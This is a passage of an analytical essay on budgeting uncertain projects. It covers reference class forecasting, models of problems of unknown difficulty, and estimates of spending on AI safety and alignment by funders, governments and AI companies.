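Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree that scope changes raise costs, but argue that underestimation is the root cause because planners know such changes are common and still allow too little for them. They also accept that the sample is not representative, but think it understates overruns because managers of badly run projects have reasons to withhold their figures. That is plausible, though nobody can check it without data from the missing projects. They add that the results are statistically significant, which addresses concerns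 about the sample's size but not about how projects were selected.

How often projects overrun is less disputed than the language suggests. Love's own earlier study of 58 Australian transport projects found that 95% went over budget, even when measured from the signing of contracts. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also cite a report by the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which found that most projects finish close to their announced costs. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that the report assumed no early overruns for the 68% of projects without early data, and dropped 56 of the largest overruns from a database of 542 projects. Of 51 projects whose figures the institute collected by hand, 65% went over budget.

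Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, argued that the data behind the optimism explanation rest on "methodological artifacts". Cantarelli and colleagues describe other objections to this explanation, including that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic and that large projects use teams of estimators, whose individual biases may partly cancel out.

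The argument from one-sided errors is also weaker than it looks, because honest estimates can be too low most of the time. On the curve for NASA's missions, the most likely final cost is 1.05 times the initial budget. The curve is so lopsided that an estimator who honestly reported that cost would see it exceeded 78% of the time. In Smart's data, 86% of missions went over budget. Much of the pattern could therefore come from giving the most likely cost when the budget should have used the median or the mean. This would not explain overruns in fields where typical costs are far above the estimates, as with nuclear projects.

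The cause of past overruns matters less to someone setting a budget than the dispute suggests. An uplift corrects for both optimism and the habit of quoting the most likely cost, as long as the new estimators have the same fault. If the old overruns came from scope changes, the uplift suits a funder who will allow similar changes but is too large for one who will refuse them. Errors in the data would make the uplift wrong.

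Correction is hardest when sponsors understate costs deliberately. If a sponsor wants a project to appear to cost $1 billion and knows that officials will add 40%, the sponsor can submit an estimate of $714 million. Flyvbjerg wrote in 2006 that the method has little potential where politics is the main cause of low estimates. Kahneman told Park in 2015 that it should work even there, provided an independent body does the check.

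### Tests of the method

Park compared costs before and after the UK adopted the method. In an earlier government study of 50 large public projects, costs had exceeded estimates by 38% on average. In 39 transport projects approved after 2003 and finished before 2019, the average overrun was 5%.

That comparison exaggerates the improvement. The earlier study covered many kinds of public project, but 35 of the later 39 were roads, which tend to have smaller overruns. The later budgets also included the uplift. British guidance from 2004 put the P50 uplift for roads at 15%, and the average road in Flyvbjerg's international data cost 20% more than estimated. With a 15% uplift in its budget, that average road would have overrun by about 4% (1.20/1.15 = 1.04), close to the 4.7% average for Park's roads. The change in the kind of project and the uplift could therefore explain almost all of the difference,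 even if roads became no cheaper to build.

That doesn't count against the method, whose purpose is to make budgets realistic. A better test is whether projects stay within budget as often as the stated confidence level implies. The British budgets were set at P50, and 24 of the 39 projects (62%) stayed within them. Chance could easily explain the excess over 50%, so the budgets were about right or slightly cautious.

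Park also studied 68 American transport projects whose planners had simulated their risks by computer, much as NASA does. The planners budgeted at P70, so about 70% of the projects should have stayed within budget, but only 53% did, a shortfall too large to explain by chance. This is the best evidence here that a record of past projects gives more accurate probabilities than a team's own risk model, although the two countries also differ in other ways.

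Park's study is also limited because it leaves out canceled projects and measures costs only after full design, by which point much of the growth has usually happened. Eight British projects with private financing averaged 9% over budget, compared with 1% for the 11 in the earlier study, but both groups are very small. One project went 176% over budget, so a project with a sound P50 budget can still overrun severely.

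Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on the method. Cantarelli has written with Flyvbjerg, and another of the authors, Jeffrey Pinto, has written with Love, so the review is not the work of one side. They found the results mostly favorable but mixed:

- In Turkey, a study of 420 public buildings found that the method improved early estimates. Once designs were complete, other statistical methods did better.
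- In Iceland, officials' existing estimates for 110 transport projects were already accurate enough that there was little reason to change.
- In Denmark, a long-term study of one very expensive public project found no improvement, because the people involved continued to shape the estimates to suit their interests.
- At nine American nuclear plants, traditional methods sometimes gave better estimates of the cost of dismantling them at moderate levels of confidence. Reference class forecasting tended to do better when a funder wanted a high level.

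Most such tests apply the method to finished projects. They can show that a corrected estimate would have been closer to the final cost, but not how people would have behaved with the larger budget.

A more accurate estimate also does not guarantee better decisions. A study of 57 hydroelectric dams financed by the World Bank found that uplifts would have stopped some dams that lost money, but also some that were worth building. Overall, the method did not improve the economic results. Applying the same percentage uplift to every dam does not distinguish good dams from bad ones, so a funder still needs to know how a particular project differs from the others.

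### Whether a larger budget invites larger spending

If managers spend whatever they receive, an uplift can cause the spending it predicts. A mission that could have cost $1.3 billion may cost $1.9 billion because NASA budgeted $1.9 billion. The project would be on budget, and its final cost would enter the reference class as evidence that the uplift was needed.

NASA takes this risk seriously. Bitten and Hunt compare it to the way drivers with antilock brakes have been found to drive faster and brake later. They expect a project manager with spare money to find a use for it, such as an additional test. IMAP's managers did something similar with their unspent development reserves. Extra testing may be worth paying for if it prevents a failure in space.

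Nobody has measured well how much an uplift itself raises spending. Cantarelli and colleagues call for researchers to follow projects after they receive an uplift, and suggest starting with classroom experiments. The roads in Park's study allow a rough check. If they received the standard 15% uplift, they cost about 20% more than their uncorrected estimates, the same overrun as the average road in Flyvbjerg's older data. If managers had spent the uplift freely, the figure should have been higher. The comparison mixes countries and periods, so it can rule out only a large effect.

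NASA's main protection is to keep part of the money at headquarters, so that a project has to ask for it. Cantarelli and colleagues also recommend that one team make the first estimate and an independent team apply the uplift. They suggest that a partial uplift could be worse than either a full one or none, because adding 20% when the record supports 60% may be too little to prevent an overrun but enough to encourage extra features.

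A funder could also set a limit on cost growth in advance. Smart considered a rule under which NASA would cancel any mission whose cost doubled, which would give managers a strong reason to submit realistic budgets. The rule would have ended 17 of the 112 missions, including the Hubble Space Telescope.

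## Estimating the cost of a problem nobody knows how to solve

An uplift is useful only if the estimate it multiplies has some basis. Engineers can list the parts of a $1 billion space mission, and the costs of 112 earlier missions suggest how far estimates based on such lists fall short. Nobody can write that list for a cure whose mechanism is unknown, so adding 90% to the figure in a grant proposal only makes an arbitrary number larger. The reference class is also misleading because it consists mostly of finished projects, while the new problem may have no solution at any price.

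A forecaster can instead give a chance of success for each level of spending, such as 15% if researchers spend another $1 billion and 50% if they spend another $9 billion. P50 and P80 budgets are the points on this kind of curve where the chance of success reaches 50% and 80%. For a problem without a known method, though, the curve may level off at, say, 60%, and then there is no P80 budget.

### Difficulty as an unknown amount of money

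Cotton-Barratt described a simple way to draw this curve in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). In this model, a problem's difficulty is a fixed amount of resources, D. Researchers solve the problem once total spending reaches D and achieve nothing before that. Nobody knows D, so the forecaster has to estimate how likely each possible value is.

The model applies to problems that people need to solve only once and can't easily compare with others, such as proving a theorem. Someone proofreading a long book, by contrast, can time a few pages and estimate the rest. Breaking a research problem into parts helps much less with estimation, because one part may contain nearly all the difficulty.

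Suppose a forecaster has no idea whether a problem will take $100 million, $1 billion or $100 billion to solve. Cotton-Barratt spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude, so the cost is as likely to fall between $1 billion and $10 billion as between $10 billion and $100 billion. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. Spreading belief evenly over every dollar up to $100 billion may look neutral, but it implies a 90% chance that the cost exceeds $10 billion. The log-uniform distribution suits people who are very unsure, and the Global Priorities Project essay suggests that such people should give no tenfold range more than about a 30% chance of containing the cost.

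If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, the chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is

ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of z adds the same amount to ln(z/x), and therefore the same chance of success. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion helps as much as going from $10 billion to $20 billion, which costs ten times more.

Spending money without success changes the probability curve for D. Suppose that before work began, the forecaster saw a 40% chance that D was below $1 billion, a 30% chance that it was between $1 billion and $10 billion, and a 30% chance that it was between $10 billion and $100 billion. Researchers have now spent $1 billion without success, which rules out the first range. The other two ranges totaled 60%, so each now has a chance of 30 ÷ 60, or 50%.

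A second version of the model sets no upper limit on the cost. Someone who knows nothing about a problem's scale should have beliefs with the same shape whether the unit is dollars or billions of dollars, which leads to a Pareto distribution. Once researchers have spent z without success, the chance that the problem needs more than a larger total t is (z/t)^α, where α is higher for problems the forecaster thinks are easier. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, proposed this distribution for the time until researchers can see a clear path to artificial general intelligence, or AI with broad human abilities. They also derived it from Laplace's rule of succession, a method for estimating the chance of an event that has not happened yet.

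### A 50% chance from a tenfold increase

The forecaster now sees a 50% chance that raising total spending from $1 billion to $10 billion will solve the problem. The next $1 billion would double the total. Under the log-uniform version, a doubling covers ln 2 ÷ ln 10 = 0.301 of a tenfold range, so its chance of success is

0.5 × 0.301 = 0.15, or 15%.

The Pareto version first needs a value for α. A 50% chance of failure after a tenfold increase means that 10^−α = 0.5, so α = ln 2 ÷ ln 10 = 0.301. The chance of success from one doubling is then

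1 − 2^−0.301 = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, or 19%.

If that doubling fails, the one after it also has a 19% chance.

| Total spending | Chance of success, log-uniform up to $100 billion | Chance of success, Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 15% | 19% |
| $4 billion | 30% | 34% |
| $10 billion | 50% | 50% |
| $40 billion | 80% | 67% |
| $100 billion | 100% | 75% |
| $1,000 billion | 100% | 88% |

The curves nearly agree up to $10 billion because the forecaster's judgment fixes both of them there. Beyond that they separate quickly, and the P80 budget is $40 billion on the log-uniform curve but $210 billion on the Pareto curve. The average cost is about $21 billion on the log-uniform curve, but the Pareto curve has no finite average when α is 1 or less, because enormous costs are too likely. Such a problem may therefore have no finite expected cost for a funder to use.

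### The value of another dollar

Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, uses the log-uniform version to work out what extra spending is worth. A solvable problem will probably be solved eventually, so the main effect of extra money is to bring the solution forward. The calculation uses these quantities:

- R(0) is what everyone together spends on the problem this year, and f is the yearly growth rate of that spending.
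- z is total spending so far.
- y is some larger total, and p is the chance of a solution by the time spending reaches it.
- B is the benefit of having the solution one year sooner, in present value and the same for every year.

If the field is spending R dollars a year when the solution arrives, an extra dollar spent today makes it arrive 1/R of a year earlier, which is worth B/R, where B is the value of having the solution a year earlier. At $5 billion a year, an extra dollar saves about six thousandths of a second. This assumes that other funders don't change their plans in response.

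Spending in year n is R(0) × (1 + f)^n. Total spending grows at the same rate, so it reaches y after N years, where N = ln(y/z) ÷ ln(1 + f). Because the total grows by the same percentage every year, each year has the same chance of success, p/N. The expected benefit over all N years is

(p/N) × (B/R(0)) × [1 + 1/(1 + f) + 1/(1 + f)² + …].

When growth is slow, N is close to ln(y/z) ÷ f, and the sum in brackets is close to (1 − z/y) ÷ f. The growth rate cancels, which leaves

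value of an extra dollar ≈ p × B × (1 − z/y) ÷ (R(0) × ln(y/z)).

If y is many times larger than z, the factor (1 − z/y) is almost 1, and leaving it out gives Cotton-Barratt's formula:

value of an extra dollar ≈ p × B ÷ (R(0) × ln(y/z)).

A funder who pays for all the work chooses instead between spending a dollar now and investing it for a year first. Spending an extra dollar now adds k/z to the chance of success, where z is the total spent so far and k = p ÷ ln(y/z). Spending now is therefore better until z reaches kB/i, where B is the yearly benefit and i is the interest rate. With interest at 3% and a 50% chance of success within 1,000 times the spending so far, the funder should keep spending until the total reaches a little over twice the yearly benefit.

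Cotton-Barratt tries the formula on fusion with rough guesses: $5 billion of spending a year, a benefit of $1 trillion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending is 100 times what it is now. Since ln 100 is 4.6, the value of an extra dollar is

0.5 × $1,000 billion ÷ ($5 billion × 4.6) = 22,

or $22 of benefit to society. An early solution also frees money that other funders would have spent on the problem. If that money is worth 80 cents on the dollar elsewhere, and spending grows as fast as the interest rate, this adds only about 9 cents.

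The result depends surprisingly little on how hard fusion is. If a 50% chance requires 10,000 times the spending so far instead of 100 times, the return on an extra dollar only falls from $22 to $11. The guesses about the chance of success and the annual benefit matter much more. With a 10% chance and a benefit of $200 billion a year, an extra dollar returns 87 cents, so spending more is no longer worthwhile. Cotton-Barratt thinks the model's assumptions usually throw the result off by no more than a factor of two or three, not counting errors in the numbers people put into it.

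The formula also gives no date for success. If spending grows 5% a year, the fusion example spreads its 50% chance over the next 94 years, or about half a percent a year. This assumes that funding keeps growing throughout, although American fusion budgets shrank after the mid-1980s. The $22 is an estimate of worth, like Jones's share of GDP, not a forecast of what commercial fusion will cost.

### Where the chances come from

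Readers of the first essay asked why difficulty should follow a Pareto distribution, and whether the difficulty of any set of solved problems does. Cotton-Barratt replied that the essay did not try to justify that distribution and referred them to Fallenstein and Mennen, whose arguments are mostly about how to represent ignorance of a problem's difficulty.

There is some evidence for equal returns to each doubling. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) cites data on drug approvals and past research progress. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (Kwa, 2022) notes that mathematicians have proved a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year while the number of mathematicians grew exponentially. But this evidence covers many problems at once, and a field can progress steadily for a century while making no progress on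 one famous problem. The pattern is therefore more useful for budgeting a whole field, such as mathematics, than for budgeting the proof of a single theorem.

Forecasters can at least show how much their starting beliefs matter. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, published a report on when people might build artificial general intelligence. The report starts from several probability distributions, based partly on comparable cases, then gives more weight to those that best fit the fact that nobody has built it yet.

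The assumption that each doubling of spending adds equally to the chance of success also fails when people know something about the problem's structure. One reader of Kwa's essay gave the example of a COVID-19 vaccine. When the disease appeared, raising spending from $100 billion to $200 billion could have solved the problem, but raising it from $1 million to $2 million could not, because making and distributing billions of doses costs far more than that. When there is a slow but certain method, success becomes very likely once the budget can pay for it, and further doublings add little.

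Kwa uses the model to argue that most problems worth considering differ in tractability by less than a factor of 100. If a typical problem has a 10% chance of being solved when resources double, one ten times less tractable needs about a thousandfold increase for the same 10% chance. Kwa thinks few solvable problems are that hard. The exceptions include problems nobody has a plan for solving, such as teleportation, which might first need new laws of physics. A reader added that a student who has tried every technique they know on a problem, and can't learn new ones, could reasonably expect less than a 1% chance of solving it with another 100 hours of work.

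### Money that does not add up

In the model, every past dollar counts toward the same total, but work on one approach may be useless for the next. *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* describes finishing the easy parts of a project, finding that the hard part could not work, and throwing most of the rest away. The search for human cancer viruses produced something useful, but in a way its planners had not expected.

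Deciding which past work to count can matter more than choosing the curve. In the example above, if only $100 million of the $1 billion already spent was relevant to the approach researchers now favor, the next $1 billion would multiply the relevant total by 11 instead of 2. A forecaster who still expects a 50% chance of success from a tenfold increase would then raise their estimate from between 15% and 19% to just over 50%. Because excluding past failures makes success look more likely, a funder should ask why they were excluded.

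Some progress also needs time, people or discoveries that a program can't buy. NASA concluded that extra money would probably not have made Apollo's lunar module ready sooner, and the genome project depended on machines that a private company developed outside the project's budget. If the missing discovery is likely to come from another field, doubling the program's spending may hardly change when the problem is solved. A neglected field may also be unable to spend the money. One of Kwa's readers had looked into funding adaptation to extreme heat and found no organizations to give to. Cotton-Barratt's essay allows a forecaster to lower the result for problems that are not yet solvable, such as sending people to other stars, but gives no rule for how much to lower it.

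Another weakness is the assumption that a problem is either fully solved or not solved at all. Cotton-Barratt conceded this when a reader raised it. American cancer researchers have not found a general cure, but the country's cancer death rate has fallen by about 29% since 1971. A forecaster can draw a separate curve for each level of success in such cases.

### Problems with no solution or with a deadline

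Another reader asked how long Cotton-Barratt would expect to practice a levitation spell from *Harry Potter* before it worked. Cotton-Barratt agreed that the basic model assumes a solution exists, and suggested multiplying the result by the chance that one exists. This adjustment is enough for a decision today, but someone funding a program for decades also needs to know how failure should change the estimate.

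Suppose a funder thinks the problem has a 50% chance of being solvable and assumes the curves above apply if it is. Spending then rises tenfold without success. If the problem is solvable, it had a 50% chance of remaining unsolved at this point, so the chance that it is solvable falls from 50% to about 33% (0.25 ÷ 0.75).

| Chance of success from the next doubling | Before the tenfold increase | After it fails |
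|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 7.5% | 10% |
| Pareto | 9.4% | 6.3% |

Failure raises the chance that the next doubling succeeds in the log-uniform version and lowers it in the other. It rises only because the log-uniform version has an upper limit, so the solution can't be much further away if the problem is solvable at all. A funder who chose that limit for convenience should not find the rise encouraging. The chance per dollar falls sharply in both versions, since the next doubling now costs ten times as much.

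*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) describes a different error, which comes from relying on a single best guess at the difficulty. Suppose the world will spend $5 billion on a problem and the best guess is that it needs $8 billion. An extra $4 billion, for a total of $9 billion, then looks decisive. But if the difficulty is log-uniform between $1 billion and $100 billion, the extra money raises the chance of success by only ln(9/5) ÷ ln(100), or 13 percentage points.

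In reply to finm, Cotton-Barratt pointed out that a best guess can also make extra work look worse than it is. If the guess were $20 billion, the same $4 billion would seem useless, although it would still add 13 points. Cotton-Barratt also objected that extra effort often changes when a problem gets solved rather than whether it does. Finm answered that the essay assumed people need the solution by some date. That assumption fits problems where a late solution is worthless, as it might be for AI alignment. For those problems, the funder should multiply the increase in the chance of success by the value of succeeding. The formula with R(0) is for problems where a late solution is still useful.

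### When to drop an approach

Because Cotton-Barratt's model adds all effort together, it can't show when researchers should give up on one approach and try another. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models that decision. A solver can think of a new approach at a fixed cost, but any approach may be unworkable. Effort on a workable approach leads to a breakthrough after a random time, which is shorter on average if the problem is easy. The solver doesn't know whether the approach is workable or whether the problem is easy, so a long stretch without a breakthrough could mean a bad approach or a hard problem.

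If the solver knew the difficulty, the best plan would be to put a fixed amount of effort into each approach and then drop it for good. Wu proves that when the difficulty is unknown, the solver should instead drop the first approach after a while, give the second the same amount of effort, and then work on both before looking for a third. The effort each approach should receive before the solver looks for another rises with every round.

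In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being workable, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and breakthroughs come twice as fast if it is easy. The solver works on the first approach until time 1.06, on the second until 2.12, and on both until 2.25, then starts a third. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives the following chances.

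| Time | Problem is hard | First approach is workable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 1.06 | 60% | 41% |
| 2.12 | 69% | 43% |

The first approach looks slightly better after the second one fails, because a hard problem would help explain why the first had produced nothing. A new approach looks worse, since it would face the same hard problem. While the solver works on the second approach, the expected success rate of a new approach falls by about 7%, compared with less than 1% for the first.

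Wu also finds that a solver who thinks even a hard problem is solvable should never stop looking for new approaches. After a very long failure, the solver concludes that every approach so far was unworkable. Unworkable approaches give no evidence about the problem's difficulty, so the solver becomes as hopeful as at the start. If a hard problem is impossible, the solver stops after a certain number of approaches. A funder can't use either result to decide when to stop paying, because the only downside of effort in the model is delay, while researchers need salaries every year.

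Wu proves these results for a simplified solver and does not test them on real research programs. Still, they give a funder good reason to drop an approach only provisionally. Keeping its data, and perhaps a few of its people, makes it cheaper to return to if the alternatives also fail. A rule of permanently closing every approach after two years suits only problems whose difficulty is already known.

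How a funder pays researchers also affects how many approaches they try. Wu considers an investor who gives an entrepreneur a share of any success but can't see how the entrepreneur searches. The entrepreneur does all the work of thinking up new approaches but gets only part of the reward, and so tries too few and stays with each one too long. Grants that pay directly for starting new approaches might reduce this problem.

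## Finding and checking the sums proposed for alignment

Most published totals for alignment cover the wider field of AI safety, which also includes security, policy, preventing misuse and training new researchers. Proposed sums range from tens of millions of dollars for one organization to trillions of dollars a year for the United States. They differ so much partly because they measure different things, and none of the sums below is a forecast of the cost of solving alignment.

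### What funders and governments spend

The fullest recent count of AI safety funding is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a charitable funding platform, which updated it on November 1. Its entries for 13 funders add up to about $570 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. Manifund warns that many of the figures are best guesses, and that some money appears twice because one funder gives through another.

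More than half of both totals comes from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion expected in 2026. For 2025, Manifund lists $409 million, because it adds up two funds with wider purposes. The Counterfactual, a newsletter, reports $140 million for the technical safety team alone, which is the best starting point for estimating what Coefficient Giving spent on alignment that year.

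Totals for the whole field vary in the same way. The software engineer Stephen McAleese estimated from grant databases that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024, according to *Future-proofing*, a New York Times article reprinted by DT Next. Coefficient Giving says it alone committed more than that in the same year. For 2025, *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) counts $220 million for "strict" AI safety, well under half of Manifund's total.

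The large figure for 2026 is also mostly commitments, some of which will take years to spend. Coefficient Giving's recent grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization; more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research; and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Manifund expects another $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, but by November the foundation had not published a list of its grants. The foundation's program also covers biological threats, cyberattacks and AI's effects on young people.

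Manifund's table leaves out governments. Britain's AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025, which paid for tests of AI models' dangerous abilities as well as alignment research. It also runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several charities, so adding up government, company and charitable spending would count some of that money more than once.

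Counts of people have the same problem. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that technical AI safety had the equivalent of 600 full-time staff in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and that other safety work had 500, up from 100. A reader pointed out organizations that the count had missed. The Counterfactual estimates that a few thousand people work on AI risk.

### Why company spending is hard to see

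AI companies may spend more on safety than all the charities combined, but they publish very little about it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company divides its computing power. Safety work used about 6% of the computing power that went to AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The figure covers one company for about a week, uses the company's own definition of safety, and leaves out salaries.

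Even a small share of a frontier company's compute is a lot of money. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that went to research, and 6% of the research compute went to safety, OpenAI would spend $1.5 billion on safety compute, nearly as much as Manifund's 13 funders expect to give. Both shares are guesses for OpenAI, so the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

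Publications are a poor substitute for spending data. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to sort 378 titles from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by topic, and found that safety's share had fallen steeply at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI. Readers objected that the analysis had missed a separate site where Anthropic posts much of its safety work. They also pointed out that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so safety's share of published work is weak evidence of its share of effort.

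Much research also serves both purposes. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer and easier to sell, so a company can count the work under either heading. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every use of their chips and disclose totals by category. Dean and Larsen think careful auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That might be accurate enough to show whether a company had cut its capability research from 66% of compute to 20%, as in their example, but it would be much less useful for checking a safety share of only a few percent.

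### How Jones values a lower risk

The largest proposed sums come from estimates of what a lower risk is worth. Jones compares AI with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. In the model, people choose how much to spend each year until a single moment of danger, after which they either die or live out their lives. The risk that remains is

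(1 − φ) × δ + φ × δ × (1 − ξ)^(s × T),

where

- δ is the risk of extinction if nobody spends anything,
- φ is the part of that risk that money can remove,
- ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate,
- s is the share of GDP spent each year, and
- T is the number of years before the danger.

Jones recommends spending 15.8% of GDP a year in the main case, where δ is 1%, φ and ξ are both 0.5, and T is ten years. Over ten years, that adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, so the remaining risk is 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^1.58 = 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives recommendations from 5.9% to 29.5% of GDP. In ten million simulations with varied assumptions, the average recommendation was 8.1%, but in a third of them it was zero.

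The main result fails a simple check, however. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each person about $134,000. That spending lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at Jones's $10 million per life, or a quarter of the cost.

The March 2025 version of the paper appears to mix one-year and ten-year units. It counts spending in ten-year periods but values the rest of a person's life at 180 times one year's consumption. In ten-year units, that value should be 18. With this correction and the main case's other assumptions unchanged, even the first dollar spent against a 1% risk brings only about 40 cents of benefit, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending 1% of GDP becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.6%, and spending 15.8% becomes worthwhile at a risk of 10%.

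Large spending can therefore still be justified, but only for people who think the risk is well above 1%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The economist Danial Lashkari, who discussed Jones's paper at a conference, was less sure of such figures. His *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* lists ways that the survey's wording and the researchers' overconfidence could have distorted the answers.

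Even a corrected version would not forecast the cost of alignment. The closest thing to a cost in the model is ξ, which measures how much risk would be removed by spending a year's GDP. Jones assumes a value of 0.5 and tries others from 0 to 0.99, but estimates none of them from a list of research tasks. Lashkari also says that what the money would pay for is less clear than it was with Covid-19. Jones told Gilson (2026), "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is," but maintained that it was at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

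Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar sum with a different method. They compare a future with a 1% risk of catastrophe to one in which people are certain to be safe but give up part of their consumption every year forever. A planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption for that safety. The calculation assumes that the payment removes all of the risk, so it gives an upper limit on what safety is worth. It does not show whether 10% would be enough to buy it.

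### OpenAI's four-year plan

OpenAI came closest to giving alignment a budget and a deadline. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. It gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over the same four years.

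The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, test it thoroughly, and then run it on a very large scale. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement why this would take four years or a fifth of its compute. It thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade, so the deadline reflected when a solution would be needed more than how long the work would take.

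The 20% pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and the company has since bought far more. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is roughly triple that for 2025. If its compute has grown tenfold since the pledge, the full amount pledged would now be 2% of the total.

The team does not seem to have received even that. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing chips and that the team's allocation never came close to 20%. Sutskever and Leike left that month, and Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. Less than a year into the four-year plan, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups.

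Nobody can calculate a cost ratio for the plan, because OpenAI neither supplied the compute nor kept the team. Like ERDA's fusion plan, it was a conditional promise whose condition was never met, but ERDA depended on Congress for funding, while OpenAI controlled the compute it had pledged. The plan is therefore better evidence about how reliably a company keeps to its safety budget than about how difficult alignment is.

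### Budgets set as a share of AI spending

Several later proposals also set the safety budget as a share of a company's resources. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A share has the advantage of growing with the industry, but a funder can't use it to estimate when the work will be finished. If a budget doubles every year, a third of it will soon be very large, whether or not alignment needs that much.

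ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, takes the share from another industry. The post proposes that companies commit 25% of their compute to safety by the time AI reaches a certain score on an index of capabilities. The figure is the midpoint of an estimate that nuclear plants spend 20% to 30% of their capital costs on safety. But those plants pay for containment buildings and backup cooling that engineers already know how to design. Nobody can yet write the equivalent list for a superintelligent AI. Nuclear plants are also a discouraging choice for anyone who wants a predictable budget, given their record of large overruns.

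Gan's own paper also estimates what extra compute might achieve. It models an 18-month period in which AI progresses from automating programming to outperforming top experts, while a company divides its compute among safety, capability research and customers. In the starting case, safety gets 5% of compute and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Moving compute from customers to safety lowers that chance to 51%, but customers receive 11.5% less service than they otherwise would have. If the starting chance is 25%, it falls to 14%.

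Gan's model at least connects a level of spending to a chance of success, which a funder needs for a problem without a known method. But the relationship between compute and safety is assumed, and Gan describes the results as a scenario built from judgments about risk. If safety research mostly needs ideas that compute can't supply, the same 11.5% would improve safety much less.

### Sums borrowed from famous projects

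People often call for a Manhattan Project, an Apollo program or a CERN for AI safety. The policy economist Samuel Hammond, for example, called for a Manhattan Project in Politico in May 2023, mainly to argue that the government should coordinate the leading AI companies. The comparison describes a way to organize the work, but readers can easily take it as a proposed budget too.

Basing an alignment budget on the Manhattan Project or Apollo can give very different sums. The Manhattan Project cost $1.89 billion, or about $35 billion in 2025 prices, and Apollo cost $309 billion. A 2009 study by the Congressional Research Service found that each took about 0.4% of US GDP in its most expensive year, and the same share of GDP today would be about $125 billion. The choice of project and method can therefore change the sum about ninefold, and none of the three figures is based on information about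 alignment.

In January 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated that a "CERN for AI" would need €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, largely for computing power. That is several times what CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, spends. The proposed laboratory would build trustworthy AI and make Europe more competitive, so its budget would fund a large AI developer with safety among its aims. Its planners could estimate the cost of chips and staff fairly well, but they could not predict whether the staff would solve alignment.

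### Lists of what billions could buy

The Counterfactual, a 2026 essay, proposes spending billions of dollars on films, advertising, lobbying and election campaigns to win laws on AI safety. It starts from known prices, noting that a blockbuster film costs $200 million to $300 million to make and market, that Barack Obama's 2012 campaign spent $1.1 billion, and that a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement costs $10 million. These prices are reasonable for the items, but the plan's goal is political, and the essay says the field can't simply pour billions into research.

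The essay does give one useful price for research. Most senior researchers who work on making AI more capable earn $500,000 to $1 million a year, and safety organizations would have to offer about as much to recruit them. Hiring 1,000 would cost $500 million to $1 billion a year before compute, and would more than double the 600 technical staff counted in 2025. The calculation is sound, but it covers only the annual cost of a larger field, and nobody knows how many years such a field would need.

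Funders' own plans have the same limit. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind offers founders of new safety organizations from $200,000 to more than $200 million each, according to Manifund. A founder can list salaries, rent and compute for the next two or three years, and a funder can check the list later. Adding up all these plans would forecast only what the field will spend.

| Proposal | Amount | Goal | Basis |
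|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 20% of the compute secured by mid-2023, over four years | Solve the core problems of aligning superintelligence | None published |
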